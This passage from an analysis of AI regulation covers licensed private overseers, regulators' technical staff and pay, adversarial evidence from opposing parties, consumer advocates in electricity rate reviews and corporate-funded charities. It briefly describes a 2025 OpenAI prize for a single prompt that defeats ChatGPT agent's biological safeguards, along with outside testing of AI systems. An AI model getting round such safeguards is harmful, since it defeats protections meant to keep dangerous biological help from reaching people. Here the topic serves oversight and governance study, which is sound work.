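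Still, six people with an employee's access will probably learn more than a regulator that reads summaries. Gyges's criticism is mostly about what such a team can enforce. A regulator could treat embedded evaluators as one source among several. Gyges's warning would matter most if governments used these evaluators as a reason not to build any technical capacity of their own.

### Licensed private overseers

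The policy analyst Dean Ball wants private bodies to do the overseeing, with government licences. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Under this plan:

1. The government authorizes several private bodies and oversees them.
2. An AI developer chooses whether to join one.
3. The body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
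4. In return, the law protects the developer from being sued for harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

Using private bodies could solve the staffing problem, because they can pay market salaries. It also gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny they could otherwise refuse. Competing bodies might discover better methods, and they could pass safety information between developers who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

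Developers may choose whichever overseer is easiest to satisfy. Credit rating agencies had a similar role before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators relied on their ratings but the companies they rated paid them. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. But to tell a strict overseer from a lax one, a government has to check some of their work, and it needs technical staff to do that. It would need fewer than if it did all the testing itself, much as the FAA doesn't need 10,000 more engineers to supervise Boeing properly.

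People who suffer harm would also lose a way to get evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so protection from lawsuits would remove one source of evidence while the licensing scheme added another.

### Pay, careers, obsolescence and secrecy

The British institute recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, despite lower pay than at AI companies. Critics of building public capacity doubt that governments can hire the people they need, but public bodies can offer obviously important work and early access to many companies' models. Perhaps only a few governments can do this at once.

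Regulators can also pay for staff with fees from industry. Von Knebel notes that drug companies fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and that approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals after approval have increased. This doesn't establish that the fees made reviewers lenient, because reviewers who approve drugs sooner see less evidence, whoever pays them.

Staff who came from industry may also go back to it. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Such people know which questions a company would rather avoid, but may be slow to think badly of former colleagues. The evidence on how job prospects affect officials is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward officials for learning their subject and standing firm. Other evidence suggests that commissioners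 who later join the industry become more supportive of it in their final year in office. An agency could take people off decisions about a company once they start looking for a job there. A long ban on taking industry jobs would do more to prevent favours, but would put off some of the specialists the agency wants.

A third objection is that any test a regulator builds will soon be out of date. Companies have this problem too. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models could work on their own had become too easy by February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. If safe and unsafe triage tools both pass a regulator's test 99% of the time, the test can't tell them apart. So a regulator should spend its money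 on people who can keep writing new tests, and treat any particular test as temporary. Outdated tests are a bigger problem for a regulator without its own technical capacity, which would have had to decide how much weight to give those 16 opinions without the measurements METR had made of the same models on METR's own tasks.

Secrecy is the hardest of the four to deal with. Some evidence about dangerous models would help criminals or competitors, and companies will share it more readily with officials who promise to keep it private. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that keeping it private relies too much on the people who see it. Accountants can audit a company in private because they agree on how to count money, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether people might lose control of an AI system, so an expert's private verdict rests on judgement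 that others should be able to question. On this view, a regulator with excellent staff and full access could still be wrong in ways that only outsiders would notice. A regulator could publish its methods and reasoning while withholding details that would help an attacker, but it would have to decide case by case which details those are, often on the company's advice.

### Whether capacity changes rules

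The case for regulators having their own technical capacity so far rests on models, testers' findings, and disasters where that capacity was missing. Evidence that regulators write different rules after acquiring it would strengthen the case.

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2003 that the FDA reviewed new drugs faster when it had more staff, and that it made little difference whether taxes or company fees paid for the staff. Firms, too, can gain from a capable regulator. But the finding concerns the speed of decisions about individual products, and a faster agency may not be stricter or more accurate.

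To study how technical staff affect rules, a researcher could compare agencies that gained such staff at different times, as some did when a legislature raised their budgets, and look at what they required before and after. Stricter rules alone would not show that regulation had improved, since a well-informed regulator should sometimes relax a rule. In the triage example, the regulator's own test reduced the cases where it was mistakenly too lax from 30% to 15.5%, but made it too strict in a few others. The researcher would therefore also need to find out afterwards which products were safe. For AI, the comparison would be rougher. The EU can compel developers to cooperate and Britain can't, so if their testers examined the same model, a researcher could see who learned more and whether either government acted on it.

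Whether the expense is justified depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a body with the British institute's budget of £66 million a year cut the chance of error in ten decisions a year from 30% to 17%, as the test does for the decision on triage tools. It would prevent an average of 1.3 mistakes a year, and would pay for itself if the average mistake did more than about £51 million of harm. A bad rule for a single hospital product might do less harm than that, but one for a model that hundreds of millions of people use could easily do more.

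## Evidence from parties with opposing interests

A regulator doesn't have to find every fault in the triage tool alone, because other people would gain from finding them. A lawyer for a patient who waited too long would gain, and a nurses' union that distrusts the tool might too. Evidence or argument from them would be adversarial input, meaning it comes from a party that gains if the firm's claims turn out to be wrong.

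Consulting widely doesn't guarantee evidence from parties with opposing interests. A health regulator could hear from 200 AI companies and 100 hospitals that have already bought triage tools without hearing from anyone who has looked for failures. A neutral expert, such as a university statistician, will assess a vendor's submission fairly but has no particular reason to spend a month looking for a trial that the vendor left out. An opponent does have a reason, but will also leave out whatever makes the tool look good.

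### When opponents bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on parties that can withhold evidence but can't fake it. An official who understands the parties' motives and knows what evidence they might hold may learn everything from just one of them by treating silence as bad news. Competition between parties doesn't generally protect an official who takes the evidence at face value, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

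Suppose the vendor tried its tool on the same number of patients in each of 12 hospitals. The tool made serious errors with 1% of patients in eight hospitals and 7% in the other four, so the true average is 3%. The official averages whatever results arrive.

| Who can submit results | What the official sees | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor alone | The eight good hospitals | 1% |
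| The vendor, and a rival that also wants a light rule | The eight good hospitals | 1% |
| The vendor, and a patients' group with all the records | All 12 hospitals | 3% |
| The vendor, and a patients' group that knows about one bad hospital | Nine hospitals | 1.7% |

When the patients' group and the vendor both have full records, the official gets the right answer without understanding anyone's motives. The patients' group gains by submitting another result whenever the estimate is too low, and the vendor gains by doing so whenever it is too high, so they continue until nothing is missing. The rival vendor adds nothing because it favors the wrong answer as much as the first vendor does.

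Opposition also helps if the parties design the tests. When the vendor alone designed the test, it got the light rule 60% of the time and the regulator was wrong in 30% of cases. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that adding persuaders, or making their preferences less alike, can't reduce the information revealed. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, give a stronger result for directly opposed parties who can each run independent tests. If there are only two possibilities, such as safe and unsafe, the tests reveal the whole truth as long as the parties care about the result.

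In the triage example, a tool that passes the vendor's test is only 50% likely to be safe, but officials still choose the light rule. A critic who wants strict rules can only gain by testing that tool properly, since half of those light rules would then become strict. The vendor has the same reason to test any tool that officials think is probably unsafe. As a result, the regulator chooses the light rule for exactly the 30% of tools that are safe, whereas with its own imperfect test it chose wrongly in 17% of cases. But the critic must be able to test the tool as well as the vendor can. If the critic can only read the brochure, the vendor does as well as it would with no critic.

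### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

In the work discussed so far, the evidence already existed or cost nothing to produce. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how to get people to look for evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain and extend their argument in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose the regulator has a moderate rule for triage tools. Evidence of danger would be a reason to tighten the rule, and evidence of needless delay would be a reason to relax it. If both kinds turn up, or neither, the rule stays as it is. Searching for each kind costs £100,000 and has a 30% chance of finding it. The regulator can't write an enforceable contract that pays for good evidence, so it pays for a change in the rule instead.

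A single investigator who pursues both inquiries will cause a change only by finding evidence on one side and not the other. The chance of that is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, compared with 30% for one inquiry. The second inquiry costs £100,000 and adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of being paid, so the reward for a change must be at least £833,000. At that reward, the regulator pays £350,000 on average.

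Two advocates could instead split the work, one looking for danger and the other for delay, with each paid only if the rule moves in its favour. Each has a 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, chance of being paid, so a reward of £476,000 is enough to make the work worthwhile. The average cost is £100,000 per advocate, or £200,000 for the same two inquiries. If each inquiry had at least a 50% chance of success, no reward of this kind would persuade one investigator to do both, because the second discovery would so often cancel the first.

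Public investigators usually earn salaries, and many care about getting the answer right, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice. Still, an investigator who spends a year finding strong evidence on both sides and then recommends no change may appear to have found nothing. In *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents even when contracts can pay for information directly.

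This becomes more complicated when the search takes time. If the patients' advocate finds evidence early, the other advocate can at best keep the rule unchanged. It will stop looking unless the regulator pays for that outcome too, but then both advocates can sometimes earn money by doing nothing. Suppose each side has evidence to find half the time, and each of two rounds of work finds that evidence with probability 0.6. On Beniers and colleagues' formulas, each advocate would expect to be paid about £583,000 for £170,000 of work. If the advocates instead take turns and work one round each, the regulator can base the second one's reward on what the first one found and pay no more than the work costs, but each side gets only one round of searching. Giving each advocate two rounds would restore the full search, but the decision would take twice as long, and each advocate would expect about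 £245,000 for the same £170,000 of work.

*Efficient communication in organizations* (Vaccari, 2026) gives another reason for having the parties take turns. In its model, the parties can lie, but bigger lies take more effort. Hearing opposed parties in public, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement that leads to the right decision, avoids wasted effort on exaggeration, and resists collusion. The first speaker's report determines how much the second has to prove. However, the model assumes that both speakers know the truth from the start, and a critic of an AI company seldom does.

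### Informants who lean the same way

Much of what regulators hear cannot be checked. Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), consider a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn and cannot check what either says. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, the decision-maker may learn the full truth if each expert can rebut the other.

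Suppose the vendor wants clinicians to check a share of outputs that is 10 percentage points too low, and its trade association wants a share that is 20 points too low. When the vendor understates the need for checks, the association has no reason to correct it, but a nurses' union that wanted more checking than necessary would. So the regulator may learn no more from ten companies that all want too little checking than from the least biased of them.

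An official can still misuse opposed claims by averaging them. If the vendor puts the error rate at 1%, the union puts it at 9% and the true rate is 3%, the official ends up with 5%. Averaging also gives both sides a reason to exaggerate more next time.

### What critics of AI can see

These results depend on critics who can see the same facts as the firm, want the opposite outcome and can afford to do the work. Critics of AI often can't see the same facts. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen could drive cars already on the road, but most critics of an AI company can't test its unreleased models or search its logs.

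Many people whose interests conflict with an AI firm's also don't know it. A patient who waited three hours with a heart attack may never learn that software ranked someone with a sprained ankle as more urgent. If each of 1,000 such patients lost £5,000, their total loss would justify an expensive investigation, but none of them could sensibly pay for one alone.

Some of a firm's informed opponents may be in its own supply chain. Coglianese and colleagues describe how American road safety officials had to work out whether heat, low pressure, the tyres or the vehicles had caused a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres. Ford, which had fitted the tyres to its Explorer, and Firestone blamed each other in public, and each had engineers and crash data to support its case. After a serious triage error, the vendor might blame the nurses for not checking, while the hospital's records might show that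 the tool had given no warning. A regulator could ask both for their records. Before an accident, though, the hospital may want the light rule as much as the vendor does, because the rule saves staff time.

### Consumer advocates in electricity regulation

The best evidence that funded opponents change decisions comes from rate reviews in the United States, the hearings in which state commissions decide what electricity companies may charge. One of the main questions is the allowed return on equity, the rate of profit a company may earn on its shareholders' money. The company wants a high return and knows its own costs better than the commission does.

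Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for customers in these hearings. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million. The advocate has no vote, but it has the right to see everything the company files, call its own witnesses, and appeal to the courts, so the commission can't simply ignore its evidence.

In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) analysed 1,349 rate reviews covering 186 companies from 1980 to 2007. They controlled for interest rates, fuel costs, politics and lasting differences between states. They also modelled companies' decisions about when to request a rate increase, since a company that expects opposition may wait.

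| Outcome | Estimated difference with a consumer advocate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a rate review in any year | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return on equity, which averaged 13.5% | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Average company's operating income | $7.9 million a year lower, or 3.7% |
| Average household's bill, because of the lower return | $6.12 a year lower |
| Average household's bill, because businesses pay a larger share | $42 a year lower |

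In a 2006 case, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois utility commission for a return of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers in the state, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, which was lower than even its own staff had recommended. The consumer advocate had contributed analysis that the commission's in-house experts hadn't.

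There is some reason to think the lower return was more accurate here, though that isn't always so. Rode and Fischbeck's *Regulated equity returns* examined nearly four decades of American rate cases and found a widening gap between the returns regulators allowed and the return on risk-free investments, which standard financial models didn't appear to explain. If allowed returns were too high, the advocates pushed them in the right direction but not far enough.

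The 0.45-point estimate depends on the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980, because the others had one throughout the period or never had one. Most of the 16 acted in the early 1980s, shortly before allowed returns began to decline generally, and controlling for interest rates may not remove all of that trend. Fremeth and colleagues also ran a check based on which states had an ombudsman to handle complaints against government, and got a larger estimate, 0.83 points. That estimate would be misleading if states with an ombudsman have tougher electricity commissions for some other reason, such as greater concern for consumers.

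The $42 saving is less certain still, since only three states created an advocate during the years studied. If the estimate is right, the advocates' main effect was to move costs from households to businesses, although most advocates had a mandate to represent every kind of customer. Governors or attorneys general appoint many of the advocates, and may favor households because households vote. An advocate for patients could be similarly biased. It might fight hard over errors that harm current patients but say little about people who would be seen sooner if the tool freed up nurses.

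This model would be harder to apply to AI than to electricity. Rate reviews raise much the same questions each time, so a dozen people can become expert in them. An AI advocate with a staff of that size would have to choose a few cases, as the electricity advocates do by concentrating on the largest companies. It would also need the same right to see the firm's filings. Without it, the advocate would be in the same position as the patients' group that knew about one bad hospital.

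### Charities with corporate donors

Regulators tend to trust a claim more when someone with no obvious stake repeats it. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) investigated whether companies use charitable giving to exploit this. They matched the tax records of large American companies' foundations to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their data cover 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received grants from a corporate foundation and commented at least once.

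Some companies and charities naturally care about the same subjects, so Bertrand and colleagues looked at how each pair's behaviour changed over time. They found three patterns:

- A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company in the year after the company gave it money.
- The two comments were more alike in content than other pairs of comments on the same rule, and most alike just after a donation. This wasn't because the charity was using the same words to disagree.
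- When a company's recent grantee also commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. In agencies that regularly name commenters, the company's name also appeared about 33% more often.

The last result is evidence of attention more than influence, since agencies often cite comments they reject. It didn't change when the researchers controlled for how much the company spent lobbying the agency, but they couldn't see every private contact.

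The charities may have taken their positions in exchange for money. The Florida state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light and sent the state regulator comments that copied the company's lobbying material word for word. The regulator cited those comments when it cut its energy efficiency goals by 90%. The conference's director later said the conference had to support the company's position to get the money.

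A kinder explanation is that companies fund charities that already agree with them, and the money gives those charities time to write. This can still mislead regulators. Suppose ten patients' charities each study a triage tool honestly and independently, and each wrongly approves of an unsafe tool 20% of the time. None can afford to comment, so the vendor funds one that approves. If the tool is unsafe, there is an 89% chance that at least one charity will approve of it, the same as when the vendor picked the best of ten runs. The charity's support is sincere, but it is almost worthless as evidence unless officials know how the vendor chose the charity.

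On the most important rules, for every five comments from companies in the study, agencies received three from non-profits with a financial tie to a company commenting on the same rule. Corporate foundations account for only part of what companies give, and direct donations are harder to trace. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount equal to about a third of spending on federal lobbying.

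The pattern was stronger in industries where a few firms dominate, which should worry anyone who regulates advanced AI. None of this evidence is about AI companies, but the same problem could arise with universities and non-profits that depend on those companies for grants or computing power. A regulator could ask every commenter to list recent support from companies affected by the rule. It could still consider comments from groups that received support, but it should stop counting them as independent confirmation.

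### Ways to bring critics in

Governments already use several methods to help critics find evidence or get a hearing, though few were designed for AI.

| Method | Where it exists | Nearest AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded public advocate | Electricity regulation in 33 US states | The EU's scientific panel, which is neutral | Politicians control its budget and leadership |
| Payment of critics' costs | California's utility commission | British grants for AI safety research | Critics must usually spend the money first |
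| Protection for outside researchers | US copyright exemption for security research | EU rules on access to large platforms' data | A company can still close a researcher's account |
| Protection for whistleblowers | US securities regulation | California's 2025 law on advanced AI | It covers only some employees and some listeners |
| Attack testing by outsiders | Prizes for finding software flaws | OpenAI's 2025 prize for defeating its biological safeguards | The company controls the results |
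| Critics' demonstrations of harm | Road tests of Volkswagen's cars | The audit of Chatbot Arena | Critics choose what to show |
| Penalty default | California's Proposition 65 | The EU's presumption about the largest models | Firms may fight the rule instead of supplying evidence |

No AI regulator seems to have a funded advocate like those in electricity regulation. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but its members must be impartial, so their role is closer to a neutral expert's than to an advocate's.

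California's utility commission can order a company to pay the costs of a group that made a substantial contribution to a decision. This rewards useful evidence and discourages empty objections. But a small charity may be unable to wait for the money, and it may have criticized the same commission that judges its contribution. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund in 2025 for outside research on AI risks, but the fund doesn't pay people to challenge a company's evidence in a rulemaking.

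Outside researchers need legal protection because testing a system for faults can break its maker's terms of use. American copyright rules exempt good-faith security research, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research on harmful AI outputs, partly because the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law. In October 2025, the EU brought in detailed rules that let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers mostly can't get a developer's training and test records unless the records concern one of those services.

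Employees have information about their companies that outsiders lack. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which compensates some of them for a lost career. California's 2025 law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at leading AI developers. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would be poorly suited to a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

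Prizes for successful attacks give outsiders a temporary incentive to defeat a firm's safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's biological safety questions. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A regulator reading the company's summary wouldn't know how many people tried or how close they came. Without those figures, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the safeguards work. If a regulator ran the contest, it could see every attempt.

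### Making the firm prove its case

A penalty default is a rule the firm dislikes and can escape only by producing evidence. In the earlier example, requiring clinicians to check 80% of outputs by default, instead of 20%, gave most vendors a reason to show what they knew.

California's Proposition 65 requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Wagner cites the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's argument that this gives firms a reason to produce credible toxicity data, so that the state will set an official safe level. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer can submit evidence that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject it.

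Firms may instead fight the rule through politicians or the courts, without disputing any facts. Wagner describes a study of a US workplace safety standard in which industry sued to delay the rule and gain bargaining power, a tactic that helps most when a firm's factual case is weak. She also notes that American law already leans somewhat against making companies pay to produce information, which could make harsh defaults hard to defend politically.

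A strict default rule makes firms produce evidence, but that evidence may be incomplete. The triage vendor could try to escape the rule by submitting only the good results from eight hospitals. A patients' advocate with a right to the full records could submit the results from the other four. The default rule and the advocate therefore work better together, provided that the law requires the vendor to disclose every trial and punishes omissions.

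### Delay, rivals and unreliable critics

Opponents slow decisions down. Lawyers who study public participation have long worried that extra evidence can use up an agency's time and distract it from the main issues. Delay is a bigger problem with AI than with power stations, because a model may be out of date before the hearing ends. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about its July 2026 models appeared in October, even though it involved only one company and one reviewer, with no right of appeal.

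The rule that applies until the regulator decides determines who benefits from delay. A light rule benefits the vendor, while a strict one benefits the vendor's critics and leaves hospitals paying clinicians to check a tool that may not need checking. A fixed deadline for each side's evidence would limit delay by either side, but a short deadline favours the vendor, which already has the data.

Some critics are competitors. Many of the researchers who audited Chatbot Arena worked at Cohere, which sells its own models. They disclosed this and reported Cohere's private testing as well as Meta's, which makes their findings easier to trust. A less scrupulous rival could pay a safety group to attack another company's product, using the same methods Florida Power and Light used to win support. Even so, a rival's motive matters very little if officials can repeat the failed test it submits, but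 a critic's motive matters much more if they report a single alarming conversation and won't share the prompt.
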